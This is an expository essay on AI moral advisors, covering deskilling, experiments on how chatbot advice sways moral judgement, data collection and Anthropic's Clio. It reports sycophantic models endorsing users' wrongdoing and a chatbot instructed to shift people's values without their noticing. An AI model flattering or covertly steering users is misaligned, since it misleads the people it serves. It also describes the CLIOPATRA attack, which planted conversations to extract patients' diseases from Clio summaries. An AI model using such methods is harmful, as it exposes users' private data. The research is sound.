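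When someone accepts a moral claim on another person's word, philosophers call it moral testimony. Philip Nickel argued in 2001 that morality has a *recognition requirement*, meaning that to act morally, a person must act from an understanding of what morality requires and why. Flora did what a good person would have done, but by this standard her action may have had no moral worth. She is also no better prepared for the next decision, and will have to ask again if an aunt offers her beef stew a month later.

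Nickel's requirement would explain why people treat moral advice differently from factual advice. If Flora asked whether the dish contained nuts and took the assistant's word for it, nobody would think less of her. It would seem stranger if she took its word that she ought to eat the dish, because most people expect adults to have some idea why they ought to do something.

One reply is that deferring to a better judge is sometimes reasonable. O'Neill and colleagues accept that it may be permissible when little is at stake, or when someone only needs advice on how to apply values they share with the adviser. They also quote the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who allows it when people know they can't resolve a difficult issue and "reasonably expect that others can do better". A new nurse who follows a senior colleague's view on how much to tell a frightened patient seems more responsible than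 one who insists on deciding alone.

But the nurse has watched her colleague handle such conversations well. Chatbot users rarely have comparable evidence, because they can't check moral advice by counting outcomes. Nickel's requirement may be too strict, since plenty of decent people couldn't give a full justification for keeping a promise. Even if it is, people who never grasp the reasons for advice can't tell when the advice is wrong, which is enough to cause concern.

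Another reply, from Rodríguez-López and Rueda, is that users still choose their adviser and decide whether to follow the advice. Liu, Moore and colleagues agree in *Artificial Moral Advisors* (2022), borrowing Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he consults a priest, he probably knows what kind of advice that priest will give, so he has partly chosen the answer and remains responsible for what he does.

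Liu and colleagues conclude that an adviser is unlikely to correct people's biases, because users rely on the same biased judgement when they decide whether to accept its advice. They predict that users will mostly accept advice they already agreed with. An adviser that learned from users' reactions might then offer them more advice of that kind.

### Losing the skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, a co-author of that paper, developed the idea of moral deskilling. On her account, people become good at moral judgement by practising it, which includes noticing what matters in a situation. If an adviser notices this for them, they get less practice.

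People lose skills to technology all the time, often without regret. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue that moral skill is different because it is also valuable in itself, whereas map reading is valuable only because it gets people where they want to go. Becoming a better cook or driver therefore couldn't compensate for losing moral skill. Users may also need that skill in practice, when the machine adviser is unavailable or wrong.

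The *automation paradox* explains why that could happen at the worst time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of industrial plants, and the writer Tim Harford later divided the paradox into three parts in *Messy* (2016):

- *Automation hides incompetence.* A manager who has always checked difficult emails with a chatbot may seem tactful and fair for years before anyone discovers that he can't handle a complaint in person.
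- *It erodes the skills of competent people.* A manager who used to handle complaints well gets less practice.
- *It tends to fail in unusual situations, which demand the most skill.* The chatbot may deal well with a hundred ordinary complaints and then miss the one in which an employee is hinting at blackmail.

A more reliable adviser can make the paradox worse, because its users have less reason to practise and fewer chances to catch its mistakes.

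There is little direct evidence of moral deskilling. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature consists mainly of conceptual and narrative reviews. It cites a classroom study, without random assignment, that found a modest link between AI and students' development. That finding is consistent with the idea that AI displaces reflection and contact with other people, but it does not show that anyone's moral judgement got worse.

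The rest of the evidence concerns other skills. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) cites research by Kunst on wages and employment in more than 160 countries, which traced the decline in demand for skilled production workers. This is only loosely relevant, because falling demand for a skill doesn't show that people have lost it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai cite work by Dahmani and Bohbot on satellite navigation, which linked heavier use to a steeper decline in spatial memory. That is more relevant, but the researchers retested only 13 drivers.

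The most relevant evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop.

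It is hard to know how far these results apply to ethics. Someone who asks a chatbot about two dilemmas a month still makes hundreds of small moral judgements alone, such as when to apologise or whether to repeat a rumour, so they get far more practice than a driver who always follows the satnav. However, a driver soon notices a wrong turn, whereas people may not notice that their moral judgement is declining, especially if their adviser keeps agreeing with them.

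### How far advice moves people

Researchers have much better evidence that advice influences individual judgements. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in various ways, and ChatGPT sometimes recommended the sacrifice and sometimes argued against it.

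Krügel and colleagues then showed each participant one of these answers and asked for a judgement on a version of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger into its path. The researchers recruited 1,851 people and analysed the judgements of the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. The advice influenced judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view.

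When the researchers asked participants whether they would have judged the same way without the advice, 80% said yes. Yet the judgements they said they would have made also differed according to which advice they had read. Since the researchers had assigned the advice at random, many of these people must have been mistaken. Users' own reports are therefore a poor guide to how much an adviser influences them.

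In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, the same researchers analysed 1,269 people's answers to the bridge dilemma. The table gives the percentage who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Stated source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
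| A moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| A moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The argument made no significant difference. The paper suggests that people accept advice because it offers an easy way to escape a distressing choice. If so, an adviser can't satisfy Nickel's requirement just by giving its reasons, because users may follow the recommendation without absorbing the reasons.

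These experiments have limits. Everyone received advice, so the figures show the gap between people given opposite recommendations, not how far either recommendation moved people from their original view. The participants also had no stake in the outcome, and the answers came from the earliest public version of ChatGPT. By the time of the second experiment, in May 2023, ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and no longer took a side. Advice can also change when a developer updates a model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on the two best-known dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, so a user who deferred to it would have changed their moral views without hearing a new argument.

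A more recent experiment seems to contradict the finding about arguments. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas. Some heard answers they believed came from an AI, though a researcher was playing recordings. On 12 of the dilemmas, the answers went against accepted moral norms. Participants conformed more when the recordings included a sentence or two of justification, and the difference was large (Cohen's *d* = 0.80, or 0.8 standard deviations). With justifications, the supposed AI influenced people about as much as a unanimous group of human actors did.

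Venerina and colleagues say they measured how far each participant's answers were from those of a control group that had received no advice, and treated a small distance as conformity. But the AI contradicted the control group, so a small distance ought to mean that the participant had resisted its advice. The mistake may be only in the description, but until someone clears this up, the study is weak evidence that reasons make advice more persuasive.

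Only one of these experiments followed people for more than one session. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings, partly by asking questions. It argued for leniency if a participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. They discussed the other acts with a neutral chatbot that avoided moral topics.

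Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average for ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. The average for ratings it had tried to raise, which only 26 people had, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. The abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the further change during that time was not statistically significant, so it is safer to say that the effect lasted. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the persuasion.

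People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a less extreme one next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Because the persuasive conversations pushed everyone towards the middle of the scale, some of the movement might have happened without them. The neutral conversations couldn't have revealed this effect, since ratings of the acts they covered started near the middle on average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. A simpler test would have been to include a group that gave equally extreme ratings and then had neutral conversations.

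### Why people trust an adviser that misleads them

Teng and colleagues told their chatbot to change people's minds, but ordinary chatbots more often err by agreeing with users who ought to reconsider. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these users had behaved badly, but the models endorsed their conduct 51% of the time.

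Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with either a flattering or a critical chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those with the critical chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the flattering one.

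None of the experiments included a neutral adviser for comparison, so the critical replies may explain part of the gap. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody established who was in the right in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The results show that an adviser can change how people judge their own conduct, but not that the critical chatbot's users judged theirs correctly.

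Participants thought the flattering replies were better. They trusted the chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again, and some called it "objective" or "honest". A developer that trains its models on user ratings therefore has an incentive to keep the flattery. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its influence.

People also think highly of chatbots' moral abilities. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) reports that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of The Ethicist, the column that Meincke and colleagues also used. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 758 people who read dilemmas and imagined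 asking a chatbot about them. Those who found chatbots more likeable and intelligent also tended to consider them more moral. This is only a correlation, but it raises the worry that people may be judging a chatbot's morals by how likeable and intelligent it seems.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* offers some hope that people don't only want agreement. Participants read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers, and chose which adviser they would rather ask. They most often picked one that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. This adviser got 40% of the choices, about eight percentage points more than one that matched both their values and the recommendation those values seemed to favour.

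These results may differ from Cheng and colleagues' because the dilemmas belonged to other people, and it is easier to welcome disagreement when one's own conduct isn't in question. The researchers also used a questionnaire about values to predict which decision each participant would favour, so some people may have agreed with the supposedly opposite advice. Choosing an adviser also isn't the same as being influenced by one. Participants rejected all three advisers 38% of the time when they considered letting one act for them in new situations, compared with 12% when they would only be consulting it.

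### Giving answers or asking questions

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai think the solution lies in how people learn from an adviser. In their example, Rahij notices that it has started to rain. If he tells Sonja and she believes him, she is treating him as an authority. If he points at the window and she looks for herself, he is what they call a source of inspiration. She learns that it's raining either way, but if she looks, she doesn't have to rely on his word.

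Treating someone as an authority lets people learn things they could never check, such as who the last Byzantine emperor was. But it conveys facts much better than understanding, which people need to deal with a case that nobody has advised them on. People can also use advice as inspiration for their own thinking, and this works even when the source is unreliable. Suppose Rahij always jokes that Sonja, a biologist, got the statistics wrong in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. A chatbot with no grasp of ethics could be useful in the same way.

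They call an artificial moral advisor that issues recommendations an "authority machine". They would prefer "inspiration machines", and consider the Socratic assistant the most promising. Lara and Deckers proposed this design. As O'Neill and colleagues describe it, the user and the software discuss the user's beliefs and test them against facts, logic and ethics. Instead of telling Flora to eat the chicken, it might ask how her grandmother would feel if she refused, and whether one meal would break a commitment she had made.

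In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) defends his proposed virtual assistant on grounds of autonomy. Lara argues that people govern themselves when they have reflected on their values, regard them as their own and have the self-control to act on them. A machine that decides for the user bypasses that reflection, as does a nudge that relies on mental shortcuts, even though the user remains free to choose otherwise. Lara's assistant would stay neutral between moral outlooks and teach through dialogue and virtual reality. He argues that, with some precautions, it could do this better than a human teacher using the same method.

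Supporters of advisors that give answers can reply that a recommendation also makes people think. Giubilini and Savulescu's utilitarian user, whose advisor told them to give away half their income, might reject utilitarianism as a result. Conversely, a user can treat a question as an instruction. If the assistant asks Flora how her grandmother would feel, she may conclude that she is supposed to eat the chicken. Teng and colleagues' chatbot shows that a system can use questions to steer people. An advisor's design therefore affects how likely users are to think for themselves, but can't guarantee that they will.

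Questions can also be the wrong response to someone in danger. *Recognition Without Authorization* compared advice from four cheap, widely used models with the top-voted human replies to 11,565 posts on a Reddit relationship forum. For 153 of these posts, including some about abuse, threats to safety and infidelity, at least 70% of the substantial human comments favoured leaving. The models recommended leaving about half as often as people did. They often recognised the harm and used terms such as "gaslighting", but then encouraged reflection and communication.

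The forum is a biased benchmark because its voting system rewards blunt advice to leave, and more capable models may respond differently. Still, someone whose partner has threatened to kill them needs a clear warning and a number to call. A Socratic assistant should have a rule for abandoning its method when a person's safety is at risk, because safety then matters much more than preserving the user's practice in moral reasoning.

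### Whether questions or disagreement work better

Richter (2026) argues in *Limitations of Computational Morality* that people need resistance to develop critical judgement. He says good friends and teachers provide it by questioning people's ideas, while agreeable chatbots take it away. This is one reason to expect more from an adviser that challenges people, though it is a philosophical argument, not an experimental result.

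By contrast, *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), an experiment on group discussions, found that participants supported or qualified their moral claims better when their group had a supportive AI teammate. These groups averaged 0.86 on this measure, compared with 0.76 for groups without AI and 0.77 for groups with a contrarian AI. The gain from the supportive teammate was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations, and only just statistically significant.

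This result doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because a supportive teammate isn't necessarily a flatterer, but it suggests that opposing people isn't enough to make them reason better. The study scored people while the AI was taking part, so it can't show whether they would reason better alone. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice to military cadets, recommends research that repeats the advice over many dilemmas to test whether people eventually adopt an adviser's moral outlook. The case for designs that question users currently rests more on theories of how people learn than on evidence that these designs protect anyone's judgement.

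### Testing users without the adviser

The supplier of a machine adviser can test whether it is affecting people's judgement by having them judge new cases unaided, before and after a period of using it. If the cases weren't new, users might just remember what the adviser recommended. Asking users whether they feel less capable is unreliable, because Krügel's participants were bad at estimating how much the advice had influenced them.

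Suppose a company randomly assigns its 300 managers to three groups of 100 for three months. One group gets an adviser that answers questions about staff problems, one gets a Socratic version, and one gets no adviser. The assignment is random because people who choose to use an adviser may already differ from those who don't.

At the start and end, each manager works alone on ten written cases and explains what they would do and why. Half get one set of cases first and half get the other, because one set may be harder. A panel of people with different moral views has agreed on five facts in each case that a manager ought to notice, such as an employee having consented under pressure.

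At the start, every group notices an average of 3.0 facts per case. At the end, the averages are 2.6 for managers who got answers, 3.2 for those who got questions and 2.9 for those who had no adviser. The last group's small decline would have happened in all the groups without advice, perhaps because people put less effort into the second test. Compared with that group, getting answers reduced the number of facts managers noticed by 0.3 per case, and getting questions increased it by 0.3.

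If the managers' individual changes have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on each comparison is 1.96 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.28. Both effects are therefore just large enough to distinguish from chance. With 25 managers in each group, the margin would be about 0.55, and the company could easily miss a real decline.

A further group could answer a printed list of questions, to test whether the Socratic software adds anything. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) made a similar comparison for policy discussions. Some participants spent seven minutes beforehand with a neutral questioning chatbot, while others answered three fixed questions about what they thought, what they actually knew and how an opponent might reason. If the printed list works as well as the software, the company can avoid collecting its managers' private moral reflections.

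The company should also check what managers do when the adviser is wrong, because someone who reasons well alone may still defer to it. In a final exercise, the company could give some managers a fictional case with a plainly bad recommendation, such as disciplining an employee for reporting a safety fault, and count how many reject it. Afterwards, the company should tell everyone that the advice was deliberately bad.

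If the managers who get answers do worse, the company could have them enter their own view and main reason before they see the adviser's recommendation. It could also reserve immediate answers for urgent cases. Individuals can try something similar by writing down what they think before they ask a chatbot, and by settling some dilemmas without it.

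## Working out what the system must know about people

Many of the measures that improve automated ethical evaluation work by giving somebody more information about people, and as a side effect they create records about those people. For example, a company that has its managers record their own view before they see a recommendation will soon have a file on what each of them thinks about lying, loyalty and punishment, whether or not it wanted one.

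### Why better verdicts need more information

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I didn't tell my sister about the test result." Whether that was wrong depends on whose test it was, whether the sister asked, why the user kept quiet and whether the user had promised to tell her. If the chatbot is meant to apply the user's own values, it also needs to know how much they value honesty within a family. Any of these facts could reverse the verdict. A designer can nearly always think of a case in which one more fact would help, so there is no obvious point at which to stop collecting personal information.

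*Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (Klincewicz, 2016) lists four parts of the "moral AI" that Savulescu and Maslen proposed, and O'Neill and colleagues describe a fifth, the organiser. The right-hand column lists what each part would need to observe to do its job.

| Part | What it does | What it would need to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Environment monitor | Warns when conditions make good judgement less likely | Surroundings, stress, sleep, hormone levels, unwanted emotions |
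| Prompter | Points out that a situation matters morally and asks questions about it | What the user is about to do, and to whom |
| Adviser | Suggests the option that best fits the user's values | The options, and how much each value matters to the user |
| Organiser | Finds ways to meet a moral goal and reports when the user hasn't met it | The goal, and purchases or other conduct that bear on it |
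| Observer | Watches what the user does | Conduct over months or years |

The prompter and the adviser can work from what a user types about one situation. The environment monitor needs sensors that run all day, because nobody can predict when a moral decision will come up. Savulescu and Maslen give the example of a warning that high testosterone and lack of sleep make people more likely to favour utilitarian choices, so the user's present view may not match their lasting principles. Even if this effect holds on average, it is weak evidence about a particular tired person at a particular time.

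Klincewicz doubts that this monitoring would make people behave better. He imagines John, a racist who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person. The monitor tells John that the victim is Chinese and that this is morally relevant. John agrees, and takes it as a reason not to report the officer. A man who learns from a sensor that he is getting angry may likewise just prepare for a fight. Klincewicz would prefer software that offers moral arguments, which would need the facts of the case but would not need to monitor John's body.

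A user's conduct is poor evidence of their values, because people who need an advisor often fall short of their own standards. In Savulescu and Maslen's design, the user gives each value a weight from 0 to 1, and the system later adjusts the weights to fit what the user does. If a man believes in honesty but lies to his wife every week, the system would gradually give honesty less weight. It would be better for the system to point out the conflict and let him decide whether to change his behaviour or the value he places on honesty.

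### Moral data

Much of what these parts would gather is *moral data*, O'Neill and colleagues' term for information about a person's values, moral beliefs, intentions and past conduct. A system can elicit it by asking users to rank their priorities or judge hypothetical cases. It can also infer it from their choices, their reactions to its recommendations, or the beliefs of similar people. Users know what they have told a system, but they may never learn what it has inferred, which may be something they don't know about themselves.

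Storing and sharing the data add further risks. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that users might share an advisor with a partner or close friends, so that it could remind someone booking a restaurant that their partner is vegetarian. But a shared advisor might let the partner work out that the user has been asking about divorce.

Many other people would want the data. O'Neill and colleagues imagine a landlord who wonders whether a prospective tenant respects property, and someone who wonders whether their fiancée secretly thinks occasional cheating is not so bad. Employers, lenders, divorce lawyers and the police would also be interested. A government could use the data to find dissidents, and a thief could use it for blackmail. Some people, such as a parent choosing a babysitter, would have understandable reasons for wanting it, which makes it harder to defend refusing everyone. Until now,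 people seeking this information have mostly had to infer a person's values from rumour, behaviour and what the person chose to tell them.

One person's data can also expose people who never used the system, such as an indebted brother whose sister asks a chatbot about a loan. Statistics can expose them less visibly. Suppose 30% of adults see nothing wrong with secretly subletting a flat, but an assistant's records put the figure at 60% among users under 30 who work in bars and have moved twice in a year. A landlord who buys this finding can apply it to an applicant who has never used the assistant, because her age, job and old addresses are on the application form. Even if the 60% holds for people like her, a landlord who assumes they all approve of secret subletting will misjudge four in ten of them. She has no record to delete, because the finding came entirely from other people's data.

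### Morality mining

*Ethical Issues of ‘Morality Mining’* (Christen, Alfano and colleagues, 2013) defines morality mining as data mining that aims to uncover the moral values and competences of individuals or groups. The data can be quite ordinary, such as comments on news sites, membership of campaign groups, which articles a reader skips, how well someone resists temptation on a shopping site, and not eating meat.

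They think moral data is most like health data. Both concern things that matter a great deal to people, that people may not know about themselves, and that they want to disclose only in some settings. Someone who supports abortion rights might say so at a rally but keep quiet as a guest at a church that considers abortion the ultimate sin. The important difference is that other people often see moral stigma as deserved. Hardly anyone thinks a person should suffer for having a genetic disease, but many think a cheat deserves exposure. Moral data therefore tends to lack the public sympathy that protects medical records.

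Christen and colleagues also show how such knowledge could weaken someone's resolve. A married man has been using a dating site to have affairs, and decides to stop because it is unfair to his wife. The site detects the change in his browsing and sends him the offers that have worked best on him before.

There is also a case for morality mining. Smartvote, a Swiss website, matches voters to candidates and draws each voter's political profile. Christen and colleagues suggest that a moral equivalent could show people where their conduct departs from their beliefs, and that people might even have an obligation to find out. Such a gap is hard to interpret, because the same data could fit a hypocrite, someone struggling to change, or someone who does not realise that their principle applies, and each calls for a different response.

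### How well language models infer values

In 2013 Christen and colleagues knew of no real application of morality mining. Language models have since made it much easier to attempt. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat with a bot called Day for about a month. Day's instructions were to act as a curious friend and didn't mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages about their jobs, friends and hobbies. A language model then used the chats to answer a 57-item values questionnaire on each person's behalf.

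The system's answers matched the participants' own moderately well, though it tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one drawn from their own answers. One participant said that if she kept talking about her job, the system's impression of her would come only from her job.

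The model was better at imitating participants. It answered questions as each participant, using either the chats or the questionnaire scores alone, and participants rated how much each answer sounded like them. Answers based on the chats scored 77%, those based on the questionnaire 73%, and those from a random persona 51%. These percentages are positions on a rating scale with a midpoint of 50%, not rates of correct answers. The ratings also don't separate an answer's content from its wording. There were only 20 participants, all in their twenties, and the four-point gap between the chat and questionnaire scores could easily be chance.

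This suggests that an honest advisor could learn people's values roughly as well by asking them as by reading a month of their chats. But landlords and employers often can't get truthful answers to a questionnaire, so a moderately accurate guess from old messages could be very useful to them. Seventeen of the participants said they worried about companies using the technology to build profiles of people's values.

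Chat services can hold plenty of suitable text. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. Anthropic's consumer terms of August 2025 allowed it to keep chats for up to five years if the user agreed to let it train on them. An assistant with memory may also store its conclusions about a user, such as that they are hiding debts from a spouse, and these can outlast the original chat. A company cannot always keep a promise to delete chats. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case, and the duty to preserve new ones lasted until September.

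### Collecting less

The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, a principle known as data minimisation. The following procedure applies this principle to an evaluator, using the example of software that employees use to check whether they may accept a gift from a supplier.

1. **Name the decision.** "Help staff behave ethically" puts no limit on what the company might collect. "Decide whether an employee may keep this gift" does.
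2. **List the facts that could change it.** These might be the gift's value, the company's limit and whether the supplier is bidding for a contract. To test a fact, imagine every answer the employee could give. If the verdict would be the same each time, the software doesn't need to ask.
3. **Drop the rest.** The employee's name, religion and old emails fail the test. Earlier gifts pass it only if the limit applies to the year's total.
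4. **Process the facts on the user's device**, if a model small enough to run there is good enough. This keeps the details from the developer and the employer, though not from a partner who knows the passcode.
5. **Set deletion dates**, and apply them to anything the software has inferred as well as to the original text.
6. **Report only in aggregate.** The company may need to know that 40 people asked about gifts from suppliers this year, but not which 40.

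One objection is that nobody can list the relevant facts in advance when a situation is morally complex. The software can partly address this by asking questions in stages. If company policy forbids every gift from a current bidder, the software needs to ask nothing more once an employee says that a gift came from one. An employee with a harder case will have to reveal more, but only because evaluating the case requires more information.

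Collecting less also makes appeals and audits harder. The company should keep the record of a verdict until the deadline for appeals has passed. To audit for discrimination, it could ask volunteers which groups they belong to and store that information separately from the records of their questions.

Aggregate figures can still reveal information about individual conversations when a category contains very few of them. Anthropic gives the example of a report on 100 conversations that lists frustration as "low" in 70% and "medium" in 29%. Readers can work out that the remaining conversation was "high", even if the report omits that category.

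### How Clio works

Aggregating free text is harder than counting answers. Anthropic built a system called Clio, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, to study how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's design.

Suppose a man asks Claude whether to report his colleague Dana for drinking at work. If his conversation is in the sample, a language model reads it and answers a set question, such as what the user wants. The model is instructed to leave out private details, so it might write "user asks whether to report a colleague's drinking". Other software turns that sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings.

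A method called *k*-means then sorts the sentences into groups. It starts with *k* central points, assigns each sentence to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of the sentences and writes a title and summary, again leaving out private details. A final check removes any summary that still contains them. Analysts see only the remaining summaries, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones, so Dana's case would become one of many under a title such as "Advice on reporting colleagues".

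In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio matched them to the right broad category 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, the final summaries contained no private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so less careful organisations could afford something similar.

Clio limits what analysts see, but a model still reads each sampled conversation, and Anthropic still holds the original. When the company uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

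The privacy protections also lack a mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations and reading the resulting summaries. They targeted 100 invented patients who had each told a chatbot about an illness. With Claude models running the system, an attacker who knew a patient's age, gender and five symptoms could identify the disease of 26 patients when Clio analysed 1,000 conversations, 8 when it analysed 10,000 and 2 when it analysed 100,000. Whenever the attacker named a disease, it was the right one. These runs left out the final check, but Annamalai and colleagues tested that kind of check separately and found it unreliable.

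Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when the company will sample them, and those conversations would then have to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic. Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from summaries it planned to publish, and the team couldn't. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider attackers who know a study's design in advance, such as outside researchers or their acquaintances.

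Both sides may be right about different people. An ordinary user has little to fear from an attack this laborious, but a dissident might have more, because a state has the money to try it many times. Annamalai and colleagues point to a rival system, Urania, that does offer formal guarantees.

Clio is also less reliable on moral questions than on identifying topics, which is what the 94% figure measured. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask for a judgement about every conversation, Claude will supply one even when the text supports none. If asked about users' attitudes to running, for example, it might decide that someone dislikes running because they wanted a book recommendation. If asked what each user did wrong, it would find wrongdoing everywhere unless "nothing" was an available answer. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) adds that such errors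 are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind the summaries.

### One meal, with less data and with more

Aggregates can't help an advisor, because an advisor has to tell a particular person what to do in a particular situation. In an example from O'Neill and colleagues, Flora is choosing a lunch from local roast beef, chicken that probably came from a factory farm, salmon and vegan quinoa. She types in the menu and gives animal welfare, which matters most to her, a weight of 1 and the environment a weight of 0.5.

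Savulescu and Maslen's adviser scores each option against a value, from −1 if the option fully compromises the value to 1 if it fully upholds it. The simplest way to combine the scores is to multiply each by its weight and add the results. The dish scores here are invented.

| Dish | Animals | Environment | Total from what she typed | Total after purchase history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roast beef | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.00 | −0.65 |
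| Chicken | −1.0 | −0.3 | −1.15 | −0.45 |
| Salmon | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Quinoa | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.30 | 0.67 |

The advisor recommends quinoa. Suppose it can also see Flora's purchases and wristband readings. She has bought chicken most weeks this year, so it cuts her weight for animal welfare from 1 to 0.3, which produces the last column. It also warns her that she slept for four hours and seems stressed.

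The system still recommends quinoa. Quinoa scores highest on both values, so no change in the weights could have put another dish first. Her purchase history therefore could not have changed the decision. The warning about sleep might persuade her to put off a serious choice, but the waiter is waiting for her order.

If the kitchen has only beef and chicken left, the purchase history does change the verdict. Beef is the less bad choice according to what she typed, but the adjusted weights favour chicken. This isn't an improvement, because the advisor has treated her lapses as her principles, and some of the chicken may have been for her father.

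The extra data could help in other ways. If Flora regularly buys iron tablets, the advisor might suggest a dish with more iron. But it could get the same benefit by asking whether she has any dietary needs.

The second version exposes much more about her than the first. The first needs only four dishes and two values, which the software can delete after lunch. In the second, the purchase history could reveal her medicines, how much she drinks, whether she observes a religious fast and what her partner buys on their shared card. The wristband records when she sleeps and which meetings raise her pulse. If it also measured hormones, it might reveal a pregnancy before she had told anyone.

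Flora might still want to know whether her shopping matches her principles, but that is a separate decision with its own list of relevant facts. She could run three months of food receipts through software on her own phone, read the result, and delete both the receipts and the result.

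## Judging whether monitoring people is justified

Flora can run her own receipts through software and delete them afterwards. Employers and governments usually monitor people without asking them, often to catch conduct those people would rather hide. Collecting less data makes monitoring less intrusive, but someone still has to decide whether to monitor people at all.

### The God Machine

In 2012 the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined the God Machine, a computer that monitors the mental states of every human being and can alter them within nanoseconds, without anyone noticing. It intervenes only to prevent grossly immoral acts such as murder, torture and rape. When a man is about to decide to kill someone, or has just decided to, the machine makes him change his mind or forget the idea. It does not prevent petty theft, because interfering with people's freedom is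 bad in itself and can be justified only if it prevents something worse.

Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, don't think anyone is likely to build the machine in the foreseeable future, if ever. They ask whether the horror most people feel at the idea has any rational basis. The example is useful because it removes the everyday complaints about monitoring. If the machine works as described, it leaks nothing, punishes nobody and never mistakes a joke for a threat, so anyone who still objects must object to monitoring and control as such.

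Persson and Savulescu's defence starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a mechanism in a woman's brain would force her to decide rightly if she were about to decide wrongly. She weighs the reasons and decides rightly by herself, so the mechanism stays idle. She seems to deserve as much praise as anyone else, although she couldn't have decided otherwise. They conclude that responsibility depends on what actually led to a decision. On this view, people who never come close to murder would act just as responsibly with the God Machine running as they do now.

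The bioethicist John Harris finds the God Machine horrific. He thinks being good requires choosing for a reason not to do wrong, not just happening to do no evil. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) also argues that people can lose a freedom without finding out. Suppose a government secretly cancels a woman's passport. She never tries to travel, but she is proud of the passport and reassured by the thought that she could leave. Or suppose a seriously ill man hoards painkillers so that he can end his life if he needs to, and the God Machine swaps them for sugar pills. Even if he dies without reaching for them, he has lost the power to choose the time of his death.

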